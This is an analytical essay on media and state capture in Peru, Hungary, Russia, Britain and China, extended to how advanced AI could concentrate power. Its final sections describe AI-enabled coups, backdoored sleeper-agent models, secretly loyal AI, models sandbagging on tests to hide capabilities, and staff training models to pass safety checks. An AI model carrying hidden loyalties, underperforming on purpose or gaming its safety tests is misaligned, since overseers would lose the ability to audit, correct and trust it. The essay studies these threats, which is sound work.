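In *Media Capture through Favor Exchange* (2021), Adam Szeidl and Ferenc Szucs studied this kind of exchange in Hungary. They found that governments placed far more advertising with media whose owners had ties to them, and that these media reported less on the government's corruption scandals. To test whether governments were simply trying to reach those outlets' readers, they looked at what happened when an outlet changed owners or its owner changed sides. In February 2015, the businessman Lajos Simicska publicly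 broke with his longtime friend, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán. State advertising in Simicska's media then fell sharply, too quickly for a change in readership to explain, and those outlets became more willing to cover corruption.

The timing is good evidence that the advertising went where it did for political reasons. It is harder to tell whether the two sides were trading favours. An owner who admires the prime minister might go easy on him without being rewarded, and officials might reward a friend without asking for anything in return. Szeidl and Szucs estimate that trading increased the favours on both sides, but this depends on the assumptions of their economic model. They also don't measure whether the missing stories changed any votes.

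### Votes and an independent channel in Russia

The best evidence on how media ownership affects votes comes from Russia's parliamentary election of December 1999. NTV, which belonged to the businessman Vladimir Gusinsky, was then the only national television channel independent of the government, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared election results in areas with and without NTV's signal.

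NTV had mostly taken over the network of an old Soviet educational channel, so engineers had decided much of its coverage years earlier, for reasons other than local opinion of the government. The comparison would be misleading if NTV had instead built transmitters where people already disliked the government. Enikolopov and colleagues argue that, after adjusting for differences such as town size, whether an area received the channel was largely a matter of luck.

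"Media and Political Persuasion: Evidence from Russia" found that in the 1999 parliamentary election, NTV, the only national television channel independent of the government, lowered the vote for the government party, Unity, by 8.9 percentage points. It also raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and reduced turnout by 3.8 points. These are very large effects, since Unity won only about 23 percent of the national vote.

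The main threat to this result is that areas with a good signal may have differed in some way the adjustments missed. To check for this, Enikolopov and colleagues looked at the 1995 election, when NTV reached far fewer places, and found that the areas that later received it weren't already voting differently. That makes a hidden difference less likely, though one could have appeared between the two elections.

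Gusinsky's NTV was independent of the government, but it favoured the opposition, which the state's channels attacked. The study therefore measures the effect of giving viewers of pro-government television access to a pro-opposition channel, and some of the 8.9 points may come from slanted coverage rather than from facts that the state had hidden. Either way, the result shows how much a government could gain by changing the owner of a single channel. The state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over NTV in 2001, during a wider conflict between the Kremlin and the oligarchs.

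### What changed when Sinclair bought a station

Comparing stations in the same American city avoids the problem that the Russian government may have been unpopular in some areas for other reasons. On 1 September 2017 Sinclair bought 14 stations from a smaller company, Bonten Media Group. Ten of them, in seven local markets, produced their own news. *Yes, Sinclair Broadcast Group does cut local news, increase national news*, by the political scientists Martin and McCrain, describes how the coverage changed.

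Their full study, from 2019, used transcripts of weekday news from 743 stations between June and December 2017. It compared the change at each station Sinclair bought with the change at its local competitors over the same months. Suppose a purchased station's national political coverage rose from 12 to 16 percent of its news while its competitors' rose from 12 to 13 percent. National events could explain one point of that rise, so the study would attribute the other three to the new owner. (These figures are invented, but the real effect was also about three points.)

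The purchased stations increased their coverage of national politics by roughly a quarter. Most of that time came from local politics, which they covered roughly 10 percent less than before. Martin and McCrain measured political slant by comparing the language in each broadcast with the phrases that Republicans and Democrats used in Congress. The purchased stations moved to the right by about one standard deviation, enough to take a station from the middle of the national range to near the most conservative sixth.

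If Sinclair had only been giving local viewers what they wanted, its new stations should have gained viewers from their competitors. Their audiences seem to have fallen slightly instead, though the change was too small to distinguish from chance. News programmes on the stations Sinclair already owned also had somewhat fewer viewers than their competitors.

Before Sinclair bought the stations, their coverage had been moving in step with that of their competitors, which makes it less likely that they were about to change anyway. A bigger limitation is that the result comes from ten stations over four months, under an owner well known for its conservative politics. Other chains also changed the amount of local news on the stations they bought, but some increased it and others cut it.

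Politics may not fully explain why Sinclair shifted coverage from local to national politics. Sinclair can broadcast one report about Washington in dozens of cities, but a report about a city council is useful in only one. A chain with no political opinions would have the same reason to make that shift. Cost explains the rightward shift less well, because a national report costs no more to produce if it leans left or neither way.

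### Owners or audiences

The best-known evidence against owner influence also comes from counting political phrases. In 2005 Republicans in Congress called a tax on inherited wealth the "death tax", while Democrats called it the "estate tax". In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2010) counted many such phrases in more than 400 American daily newspapers to score each one's slant.

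They then used local circulation figures to estimate how much readers preferred newspapers that shared their politics. A newspaper that leaned right, for instance, sold better in the more Republican postcodes of its area. From this they calculated the slant that would earn each newspaper the most money and compared it with its actual slant. The two were close on average. Readers' politics explained about 20 percent of the variation in slant, and the identity of the owner explained far less. Newspapers in the same chain resembled each other mostly because chains tend to buy newspapers in the same part of the country, where readers have similar opinions.

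Newspapers might have shaped their readers' politics instead of following them. To account for this possibility, Gentzkow and Shapiro predicted an area's politics from how religious its residents were, which newspapers probably don't influence much, and got similar results. The finding still leaves most of the variation in slant unexplained. Some of that variation is bound to be noise, since counting phrases is a crude measure of slant.

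Taken at face value, this study suggests that who owns a newspaper hardly matters, while the evidence from Peru, Hungary and Sinclair suggests that who owns or controls a news outlet matters a great deal. The results are easier to reconcile if we consider how much money an owner would lose by slanting the news. Suppose a television station would lose $200,000 in revenue if viewers noticed it ignoring a scandal and switched channels. An owner who wants only profit will report the scandal, but she'll ignore it if the government offers her $500,000 of advertising, or if a minister's friendship is worth more than $200,000 to her. Most American newspapers in 2005 belonged to companies that had little to gain from giving up readers for political influence, and no government was paying them to do it. In Peru, Montesinos paid television owners far more than they could have lost in revenue if viewers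 had left.

How much of the audience an owner loses by slanting the news also depends on what else people would give up by leaving. People watch local news for weather, crime and sport as well as politics, and many of Sinclair's viewers probably put up with a political segment they disliked to get the rest. A newspaper reader in 2005 could get national political news from many other sources. Montesinos controlled every popular channel available to Peruvians who couldn't afford cable.

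An average over hundreds of newspapers can also hide a few unusual owners. If 95 percent of owners follow their readers and 5 percent use their newspapers to promote their friends, ownership will explain little of the overall variation in slant, even though it explains nearly all of the slant in the newspapers of the 5 percent. One such owner can still have a large political effect if they own a country's largest broadcaster.

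Gentzkow and Shapiro measured the words newspapers used, while Montesinos and the owners close to Hungary's government mostly wanted to keep stories out. Readers who are annoyed by a newspaper's language can buy a different one, but it is much harder for them to object to a missing story. When none of Peru's main channels showed a press conference by Alberto Andrade, an opposition candidate for president, Montesinos remarked that "it never existed", and viewers who hadn't heard of it had no reason to change channel.

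## Whether owners control governments or governments control owners

Montesinos paid Peru's television owners and decided what they broadcast. But in other countries, private firms have bought control of officials and used it to shape laws and official decisions to their own benefit, which economists call state capture.

### The Medici circle

In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), the economist Luigi Zingales explained how capture can sustain itself. A company with market power can charge high prices without losing most of its customers. It spends some of the profit on political influence, which it uses to keep competitors out and protect that profit.

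Zingales called this the "Medici vicious circle", after the bankers who dominated Florence from 1434. Naked Capitalism's *The Medici's Quiet Coup* (2024) describes research that combined records of Florentine officeholders with wealth assessments of every household in 1427, 1457 and 1480. Once the Medici were in power, members of their faction were more likely to hold public office, and their opponents less likely. The family had manipulated how the city selected its officials without abolishing the offices.

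Market power gives a company both money to spend on politics and a stronger reason to spend it. Suppose a tariff would bring an industry $100 million a year. If twenty equal companies share the market, each gains $5 million and would rather let the others pay for the lobbying. A monopolist gains the whole $100 million but has to pay for the lobbying itself.

According to Zingales, how easily money becomes political power depends on the source of politicians' power, the state of the media, the independence of judges and prosecutors, the rules on campaign finance, and the dominant ideology. A company can turn money into political power, and that power into more money, only if it has large profits, a way to reward politicians, and politicians who can change the rules in its favour. Antitrust action or new competitors can remove the profits. An independent press and independent prosecutors can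 make it too dangerous for politicians to grant favours.

Zingales thinks companies protect their own property or write the law to suit themselves when the state is too weak to protect property, but he also thinks a state can be so strong that it takes what they own. Natural monopolies and companies with income from oil or other natural resources are most at risk of this. AIER, a free-market research institute, replied that he overlooks governments controlling companies that remain formally private. He does consider governments that leave a firm with its owner and take most of the returns, but the circle he describes starts with the company.

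We can't tell whether a company or a government is stronger by comparing their sizes. ProMarket cites a 2016 report in which Walmart's annual revenue of $485.9 billion exceeded that of all but nine countries, but Walmart can't tax anyone or raise an army.

### The East India Company

The East India Company got its monopoly from a government and later acted as a government itself. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) notes that by the 19th century it had a private army and its own structure of government, and collected taxes.

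The East India Company's early history in London fits Zingales's circle well. Profits from its monopoly paid for political favours, and the company needed those favours to keep the monopoly. In 1695 a parliamentary inquiry found that it had spent large sums on influence while trying to secure its charter. In India the company relied on soldiers, who defeated the Mughal emperor and his allies in 1764. The next year the emperor granted the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal, where roughly 20 million people lived.

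When the East India Company ran out of money, Parliament had a chance to control it. In 1773 Parliament lent the company £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act, which named a governor-general and council to run Bengal and made the company's directors show ministers their correspondence about governing Bengal. The company still had supporters in Parliament, where many members owned its shares. In 1783 it campaigned against a bill that would have put commissioners in charge of its affairs, and the House of Lords rejected the bill under pressure from George III.

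A milder act in 1784 set up a Board of Control through which ministers could overrule the directors on war, taxes and administration, but it left the directors in control of trade and most appointments. Parliament ended the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and its remaining trade in 1833. In 1857 the company's Indian soldiers began a rebellion, and in 1858 the Crown took over the company's territory and army.

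The East India Company's army was no use against Parliament, because the army was in India while the directors and shareholders were in Britain. The company also needed Parliament to renew its charter. So for decades the company ruled Bengal while losing control of its own affairs in London. Parliament eventually won, and British ministers replaced the directors as Bengal's rulers, but the people of Bengal had chosen neither and still had no vote.

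### Loans for shares

The Russian government made itself dependent on a few businessmen and then, within a decade, brought down the richest of them. Its 1995 budget included about $1.9 billion from selling state companies, but by September the sales had raised only about $36 million. The banker Vladimir Potanin suggested that businessmen lend the government money and hold shares in state companies as security.

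*"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (Treisman 2010) describes how lenders provided the government with about $800 million against shares in 12 companies. If the government didn't repay them by September 1996, they could auction the shares and keep 30 percent of any profit. The government didn't repay, and most lenders sold the shares to themselves in auctions they had rigged. The earlier auctions for the right to lend were also suspect. At one in the Siberian town of Surgut, the local airport closed for the day, and the winner was the pension fund of the oil company whose shares were the collateral.

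The loans came before the presidential election of June 1996 and the sales after it. Many people expected the Communist candidate, Gennady Zyuganov, to win and cancel the deals. When Boris Berezovsky looked for partners to bid for the oil company Sibneft, the investor George Soros told one of his associates that the shares were worth nothing. The lenders therefore had a strong interest in keeping President Boris Yeltsin in office, and they helped pay for his campaign and supported him on television. Former prime minister Yegor Gaidar thought Zyuganov might have been unbeatable without the scheme. Potanin joined the government after Yeltsin won.

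Treisman doubts that the scheme was necessary to win the businessmen's support, since they already had plenty to fear from a Communist president. Vladimir Gusinsky won nothing in the auctions but still used his television channel, NTV, to support Yeltsin.

Treisman also thinks critics exaggerate the scheme's economic importance. The shares made up 8 to 10 percent of the value of a tiny stock market. He estimates that the managers of two oil companies paid $542 million less than the October 1995 market value for shares in firms they already ran. Potanin, Berezovsky and Mikhail Khodorkovsky together got a discount of $185 million. Berezovsky boasted that he and six other bankers controlled half the economy, but Treisman puts their companies' revenue at no more than about a tenth of national income. Revenue is a poor measure of their political influence, though, because Berezovsky and Gusinsky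 controlled two of the main television channels.

The car industry is a clearer example of Zingales's circle. Guriev and Rachinsky report in *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (2005) that carmakers usually got the protection they wanted in the 1990s, especially while the head of the largest carmaker was first deputy prime minister in charge of economic policy. After Oleg Deripaska consolidated control of the second-largest carmaker in 2000, the industry lobbied harder and won new tariffs on imported used cars. Guriev and Rachinsky estimate that these tariffs were worth $2,000 to $4,000 per car to companies whose cars sold for $4,000 to $8,000.

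### Favours from regional governments

Regional governments in Russia also gave favours to particular companies. Yakovlev and Zhuravskaya (2004), in *State Capture and Controlling Owners of Firms*, studied 301 large firms in 67 regions. They counted the tax breaks, cheap loans, gifts of state property and similar benefits that regional laws granted to each firm between 1996 and 2000. They compared firms by who controlled them, including "federal oligarchs", private owners with full control of firms in more than two regions.

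Firms that belonged to federal oligarchs received 30 percent fewer favours than the average firm, but seemed to benefit more from them. A 10 percent increase in such a firm's share of its region's favours was associated with a 5.4 percent rise in profitability. In regions where oligarchs' firms received at least half of the favours, a 10 percent increase in the concentration of favours was associated with 6.8 percent lower sales and 3.8 percent lower employment at firms that received none. Yakovlev and Zhuravskaya found no such declines where the favours went mostly to private owners with firms in only one or two regions.

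Yakovlev and Zhuravskaya suggest that a local owner depends on the governor, who doesn't want the rest of the region's economy to suffer. An owner with companies all over Russia has less to fear from any one governor. The study didn't measure this bargaining power directly, and its data have serious weaknesses. The ownership records date from 2003, so a firm that an oligarch bought in 2002 counts as his in 1996. They also say that they can't tell whether favours caused the differences in performance. Slinko, Zhuravskaya and Yakovlev's *Laws for Sale* (2005) gives broader support for the idea that capture does harm. It found that capture helped firms with political connections and hurt small businesses and firms without them.

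### The break-up of Yukos

Vladimir Putin became president in 2000. That June, prosecutors jailed Gusinsky, whose channel had cost Putin's allies votes in the 1999 parliamentary election. While in custody, he agreed to sell his media company to state-controlled Gazprom in return for his freedom. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that the state had used his detention to pressure him. Gusinsky and Berezovsky both went into exile.

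Khodorkovsky built Yukos into an oil company worth nearly $40 billion at its peak in mid-2003, according to Eurozine's *The Yukos affair*. He also supported opposition parties and publicly criticised corruption among Putin's senior officials. Russia Matters' *Khodorkovsky Marks the Spot* gives these as Putin's reasons for acting against him before that December's parliamentary election. Police arrested him in October 2003.

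Tax officials then presented Yukos with huge bills. *Destruction of Yukos*, a partisan account on Khodorkovsky's own website, says they gave the company two days to pay in April 2004 and froze the assets it needed to pay. In December the state auctioned Yukos's main production business to an unknown company, which state-owned Rosneft bought within days. Yukos later went bankrupt, and Rosneft took most of what remained. *Taxation and Expropriation* describes this as a renationalisation. The government could do this through the tax code, without a nationalisation law.

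International judges disagreed about Russia's motive for the tax case against Yukos. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the company's rights, but did not find that it had used the case as a pretext to destroy the company. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague concluded that Russia's main aim had been to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets. It awarded the majority shareholders about $50 billion, which Russia has refused to pay. Yukos had avoided taxes, but so had other Russian oil companies that survived.

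Some investors welcomed the crackdown on an oligarch. Russia Matters notes that Bill Browder, then the largest portfolio investor in Russia, cheered it. Russia later expelled him, and his tax adviser, Sergei Magnitsky, died in prison.

The government's victory over the oligarchs also didn't stop officials from favouring particular firms. Yakovlev and Zhuravskaya (2006), in *State Capture*, extended their regional data to 2003 and found that capture had not declined significantly under Putin. But firms owned by the federal government had replaced the loans-for-shares groups as the most successful lobbyists. When a 1999 law restricted tax breaks for individual companies, regional governments gave them more subsidies and cheap loans instead. The data end in the year of Khodorkovsky's arrest, so state firms were already gaining influence before the break-up of Yukos.

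### Ant Group's cancelled listing

China's government used its power as a regulator against Ant Group, which ran the payment app Alipay and arranged loans through it. Ant planned to sell at least $34 billion of shares in November 2020, which would have been the largest listing in history. On 24 October Jack Ma, who controlled the company, gave a speech criticising financial regulators and accusing Chinese banks of having a "pawnshop" mentality. Regulators summoned him on 2 November and published draft rules for online lending the same day. On 3 November the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the listing, two days before trading was due to start.

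The regulators had a legitimate reason to act against Ant Group. Ant put up only about 2 percent of the money for the loans it arranged, so banks bore nearly all the risk, and the draft rules would have raised its share to at least 30 percent. But the regulators knew how little Ant contributed before Jack Ma's speech, and the timing suggests that lending was not their only concern. In 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant, and his share of the votes fell from more than half to about 6 percent. The state brought this about without the special management shares it uses at other internet companies.

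### What decided each contest

| Contest | Who commanded force there | Could the owner move the assets? | Who needed whom | Who prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company and Bengal's rulers | The company, after 1764 | It didn't need to | The emperor had lost the war | The company |
| East India Company and Parliament | Parliament | No, since its monopoly came from a charter | The company needed loans and a new charter | Parliament |
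| Oligarchs and Yeltsin, 1995–96 | The state | Money, but not oil fields | The state needed cash and help with the election | The oligarchs, for a time |
| Yukos and Putin | The state | Money, but not oil fields | The state had a budget surplus | The state |
| Ant and Chinese regulators | The state | No, since its customers and licences were in China | Ant needed official approval | The state |

Force decided the contest in Bengal, but it doesn't explain why Russia's oligarchs did so well in 1996 and so badly in 2003. The Russian state had police and prisons in both years, but it needed the oligarchs less in 2003. Yeltsin had been short of money and expected to lose an election, while Putin was popular and had growing oil revenues. An owner who relies on a government's weakness can lose his protection when the government recovers.

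The Russian regional study suggests that owning companies in many regions also helps an owner resist a regional government, but not the national one. An oligarch could expand elsewhere if a governor treated him badly, but the president could reach his companies in every region. Similarly, a company with data centres in several countries could more easily resist any one country's government, unless it depended on that country for something it couldn't replace.

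In each of these contests, the courts either sided with the eventual winner or had no way to stop it. Independent courts can protect owners from a government that obeys their rulings, as an American case shows. In 1952 President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Truman obeyed and returned the mills, even though he commanded far more force than the steel companies did.

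Five famous contests are too few to show how much each factor matters, especially since several factors usually changed together. But they are enough to show that studying a country at only one moment can mislead. For example, anyone who studied Russia only in 1996 would have concluded that owners controlled the government.

### When both sides gain

Power can become concentrated whichever side controls the other. If owners control the government, voters can replace the ministers but not the people who instruct them. If the government controls the owners, its opponents lose people who can afford to fund a party or a television station. While Gusinsky was at odds with the Kremlin, his national television channel criticised it. After Khodorkovsky's arrest, other rich Russians had good reason to stop funding the opposition.

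It may be worse for owners and government to merge than for one to control the other, because then neither can check the other. Igor Sechin was deputy head of Putin's staff when he became chairman of Rosneft in 2004, the year it acquired Yukos's main production business. Even then, officials were divided. OSW's *The "Yukos Affair", its Motives and Implications* says that rivalries within the Kremlin had defeated an earlier plan to build a national oil company by merging Gazprom with Sibneft.

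Singh and Reuel argue that people too often describe relations between governments and AI companies as a struggle in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They sort what each side does into four modes and give an example of each:

- A state strengthens companies, as when the Trump administration removed AI rules and backed Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres.
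- A state weakens companies, as when the European Union threatens large online platforms with fines.
- A company strengthens a state, as when the Chinese AI company DeepSeek censors its models' answers about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.
- A company weakens a state, as when Meta's platforms carried foreign propaganda during American elections and dissent in Russia.

The DeepSeek example shows how a company and a government can both gain. According to Singh and Reuel, China's surveillance systems use the company's models, and state media celebrate it as proof that China can compete with the United States. Hundreds of Chinese products and government services have adopted its technology. The company gets customers and official approval, and the government gets a better way to monitor people and control what they read. Both gain power at the expense of the people under surveillance, who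 aren't included in any of the four modes.

Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they have no measure of power, can't always tell what a company intended, and leave out how each side responds to the other. Another problem is that one action can belong to several of their modes, since a grant that comes with a veto strengthens a company while limiting what it can do. A government can also depend on an AI company and fight it at the same time, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

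The scheme also treats "the state" and "the company" as single actors. It would have to classify the break-up of Yukos as a state weakening corporate power, although another company, Rosneft, gained most of the assets. It would also put DeepSeek's compliance with censorship in the same mode as another company's compliance with a privacy law, because obeying any regulation strengthens the state's legitimacy. The difference between a law that protects the public and one that silences it matters a great deal to anyone worried about concentrated power.

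## What advanced AI adds to an owner's power

A ruler or owner would no longer have to persuade people to cooperate if AI systems could do those people's work. Vladimiro Montesinos controlled most of Peru's television, but he still needed judges, congressmen and station owners to cooperate. The videotape that brought down the government reached Channel N because somebody leaked it. Vladimir Putin needed tax officials to break up Yukos, and George Pullman needed workers to build his railway cars.

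The argument that this could concentrate power has five premises:

1. People who rule a country or own a large company need many other people to cooperate.
2. Those people can refuse, leak, strike or leave, which limits what anyone can get them to do.
3. Capable AI could replace them, and it would obey whoever controls its training and use.
4. Whoever controls an AI company controls the training and use of its AI.
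5. Rivals, courts and voters might not react in time.

Each of these can be partly true. An AI that replaces half of a ministry's staff removes many people who might have refused an order, but the half who remain may include the ones whose refusal matters most.

### How many people have to keep a secret

Suppose the minister with the port contract wants to find out who has been talking to reporters by illegally searching people's private conversations with the chatbot, and she needs 200 engineers, analysts, lawyers and managers to do it. If each of them independently has a 2 percent chance of exposing the plan, the probability that it stays secret is 0.98^200, or about 1.8 percent. With 34 people, the probability is about 50 percent. If AI does most of the work and she needs only five people, it is 0.98^5, or about 90 percent.

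The plan's secrecy depends as much on each person's 2 percent chance of exposing it as on the number of people involved. If the minister could find 200 people who each had only a 0.1 percent chance of exposing her, the plan would have an 82 percent chance of staying secret. Large organisations do sometimes keep secrets. The US National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years before Edward Snowden leaked proof in 2013. The agency vets its staff, and many of them probably thought the programme was lawful, both of which would make a leak less likely.

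The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, when in practice the same events influence all of them. Suppose a terrorist attack either rallies the minister's staff behind her, lowering each person's chance of exposing the plan to 0.1 percent, or makes them uneasy, raising it to 3.9 percent. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the average is still 2 percent. But the plan now has about a 41 percent chance of staying secret, because it usually does when the staff are loyal.

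Copies of one AI model would be much more alike than 200 employees, so if one copy will search the conversations, the rest almost certainly will too. The minister can't ask an employee to help without telling him something about the plan, but she can test a model in private and, if it refuses, have someone retrain it and ask again.

A model that reliably refuses would take away this advantage. Five people couldn't carry out the search without the model's help, so the minister would have to recruit the other 195 or find engineers to retrain it. If retraining took 15 engineers, 20 people would know about the plan, and it would have about a 67 percent chance of staying secret. If the model also had an even chance of alerting an outside auditor, the minister's 90 percent chance of keeping the plan secret with five people would fall to 45 percent.

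### How few people a coup needs

Secrecy matters less to a ruler who takes power openly. Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the idea that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers. But it also counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough. A small force may therefore be able to take power if most people don't resist.

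In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson explained how coups succeed, using a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to kill one another, so they want to be on the side that will win. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that they have already won, and if nobody contradicts them, the claim starts to look true. Some invite the senior commanders to a meeting, tell them that everyone has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. A tenth of an army can win this way even if the rest would prefer the old government, because they don't know what their colleagues think.

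Mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers expect each other to obey the law. After a successful coup, the new rulers still need people to run the country. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that returned power to civilians after widespread discontent. So the premise that rulers need cooperation is truer of governing than of taking power. AI could make both easier, since robots wouldn't wait to see what other soldiers did, and AI officials could replace people who refused to work for the new government.

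### Loyal AI, secretly loyal AI and exclusive access

AI can only remove these checks if it can do the work. "AI-Enabled Coups", published in April 2025, considers systems far more capable than those of the time. They would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and could control robots good enough to replace soldiers. The report describes such systems as plausible within five or ten years.

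The evidence from 2025 was stronger for persuasion than for political strategy. Davidson recalled an experiment in which an AI posted arguments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. He remembered it being about as persuasive as the top few percent of human users. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, attributed the experiment to the University of Zurich and didn't expect the researchers to publish the results because they had broken the forum's rules. In August 2025 Davidson expected AI to become good at political strategy later than at coding or mathematics. A computer can check a proof at once, but it may take years to find out whether a political plan worked.

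Forethought describes three ways such systems could help someone take power. One is AI workers that are openly loyal to an institution's leader and put that person's orders ahead of the law and everyone else's instructions. A head of state might argue that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief as soldiers do, even though American soldiers swear loyalty to the Constitution and can refuse an illegal order. Existing military AI follows instructions, and its human operators make the legal judgments. If armies replaced those operators but kept AI that only follows instructions, nobody would judge whether an order was legal. Davidson thinks an army of robots loyal to the president would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that its text forbids one.

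Advanced AI could also add to an owner's power through secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions in AI systems to serve a particular person or group. A chief executive could order the AI systems that do the company's research to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next model. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, one of which might eventually design software for the army.

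Researchers have trained AI models to have simple hidden behaviours. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic described a model that wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only question the model failed. Neither model was loyal to a person, but the second experiment suggests that an auditor's chances of finding a hidden objective depend on how much access the company allows.

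The coup report judged in April 2025 that it would be very hard to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing, because so many people would have to do technical work on it. Like employees' ability to refuse orders, this safeguard depends on the work needing many people, so it becomes less reassuring as companies automate their research.

The remaining danger is exclusive access, where a few people can use much more capable AI than everyone else. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they may never release the ones that are best at hacking or designing weapons. A chief executive might claim he needs an unrestricted, unmonitored version of a model to do his job. If he also had a model that was secretly loyal to him, he could tell it to do badly on tests so that outsiders wouldn't learn how capable it was.

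These dangers differ for a head of state and the head of an AI company:

| | Head of state | Head of an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to the leader | Can demand it for the army and civil service, citing legal authority | Can demand it inside the company, but not in the army |
| Secretly loyal AI | Usually has no need of it | Would need it to control the state's systems, and must hide it for years |
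| Exclusive access to the best AI | Has to get it from a company or build it | Has it before anyone else |

Davidson thinks a company trying to make an army's AI secretly loyal to it would face higher technical hurdles than a president, who can do everything in public and claim it is legitimate. Five years after the company sold the army a model, somebody might run a new kind of test on a stored copy and discover the loyalty. The company would also have to worry about records of the training data and about curious employees. And an army would probably use hundreds of specialised systems from different suppliers, which a single company might struggle to control.

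A government that owned the leading AI company would have both the legal authority to put loyal AI in the army and earlier access than anyone else to the most capable models. It wouldn't need to hide anything from the army's auditors. This is a more specific reason to fear nationalisation than the general worry about state power, though it depends on the company being well ahead of its rivals.

### From owning the company to directing its AI

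Controlling a company doesn't guarantee control of its models. Shareholders choose directors, who choose a chief executive, who depends on engineers, and any of these people can obstruct an owner. xAI said that an employee made the unauthorised change to Grok's instructions in 2025. Davidson thinks the people best placed to insert a secret loyalty are those who do the last stage of a model's training, especially if they can see the code for the safety tests and teach the model to pass them. A weak owner may therefore have less power over a model than a few of the company's staff.

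An owner gains more control over her company and its AI as AI takes over the engineers' work. If the company needs 300 researchers to train a model, she can't easily make them do something they find shameful, and a rival would be glad to hire them. If AI systems do the research and follow her instructions, far fewer people are left to object.

Owners also decide what a model should do when its rules don't cover a situation. Companies describe how a model should behave in documents often called model specs, but these are incomplete, like the contracts in Grossman and Hart's theory. If two officials give a model conflicting orders during a constitutional crisis and its spec doesn't say whom to obey, the company can decide by changing the spec or retraining the model. In effect, the company has a residual right to decide how the state's software behaves.

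An AI company's owner can also lose control of its models. If a company publishes a model's weights, or a spy steals them, other people can run and alter the model without permission. If an army runs a model on its own computers under a contract that forbids remote updates, the company may no longer be able to change how the model behaves.

### Courts and elections at ten times the speed

In 1952 the US Supreme Court took about eight weeks to rule that President Truman had to return the steel mills he had seized, which was fast for a court. If events had moved ten times as quickly, as much would have happened in those eight weeks as happens in about a year and a half at the normal pace.

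*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a century of technological progress might take less than a decade once AI can replace human researchers. It estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total cognitive work done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast. The projection assumes that this growth continues until AI matches human researchers. If past events had also happened ten times as fast, the paper calculates, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to choose his response. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought that even a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different and riskier decision.

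People and institutions wouldn't speed up by the same amount. In the paper's example, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the first Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. Someone preparing to take power wouldn't have to give notice, and elections held every four years would be even less useful for stopping a takeover that took a month.

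This part of the argument is a forecast and is easy to overstate. Growth in AI's cognitive work might slow, or research might depend more on things that AI can't supply. Courts can also issue emergency orders within days, and even a slow court may be effective if officials expect it to rule against them and other people to obey the ruling. But Truman controlled the mills through people who accepted the Court's decision, whereas a president whose orders went to loyal machines could ignore the ruling.

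### When a government doesn't need taxpayers

An owner could also become more powerful without anyone planning a coup. A government that can fund itself from oil revenue has less reason to educate its people or listen to them, a problem that economists and political scientists call the resource curse. Some people expect AI to cause a similar "intelligence curse", in which states and companies earn their money from AI and lose their incentive to invest in people.

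Suppose a government that cares only about its own revenue is deciding whether to spend $10 million on a school. It makes money if the pupils' education later raises tax receipts by $15 million, but loses money if AI does the jobs they would have had and receipts rise by only $2 million. A real government might still build the school because voters want it or because ministers are decent people, but it would no longer have a financial incentive to do so.

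Most governments in rich countries get little of their revenue from company profits. Corporate taxes provided an average of 11.5 percent of OECD members' revenue in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30 percent of the Norwegian government's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. If AI companies' profits replaced wages as the main source of tax revenue, governments would start to resemble those of oil states. A government that owned the companies could take the profits as dividends and wouldn't have to tax anyone.

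*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this reasoning to the economy and culture as well as the state. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, but also because these systems depend on them. Wages make up about 60 percent of US national income and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, so firms have to pay people and sell them what they want. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and serve in the police and army, and police who come from the population may refuse to attack it. If AI took over these roles, people would lose the influence that comes from being needed, and their votes might count for less as a result.

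Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies and giving the money to everyone, would shift the problem to the state. Citizens who used to support the state would depend on it for their income, which would give it leverage over them. The state would be in roughly the position of the Chilean landlord, whose workers couldn't risk displeasing him.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the people who own AI companies may lose control too. A firm that requires human approval for every decision will be slower than one that lets AI decide, so competition pushes owners to hand over more decisions to AI. This partly conflicts with the idea that AI will make owners powerful. An owner who can't understand or safely overrule her company's decisions keeps her control rights, but they no longer give her much control.

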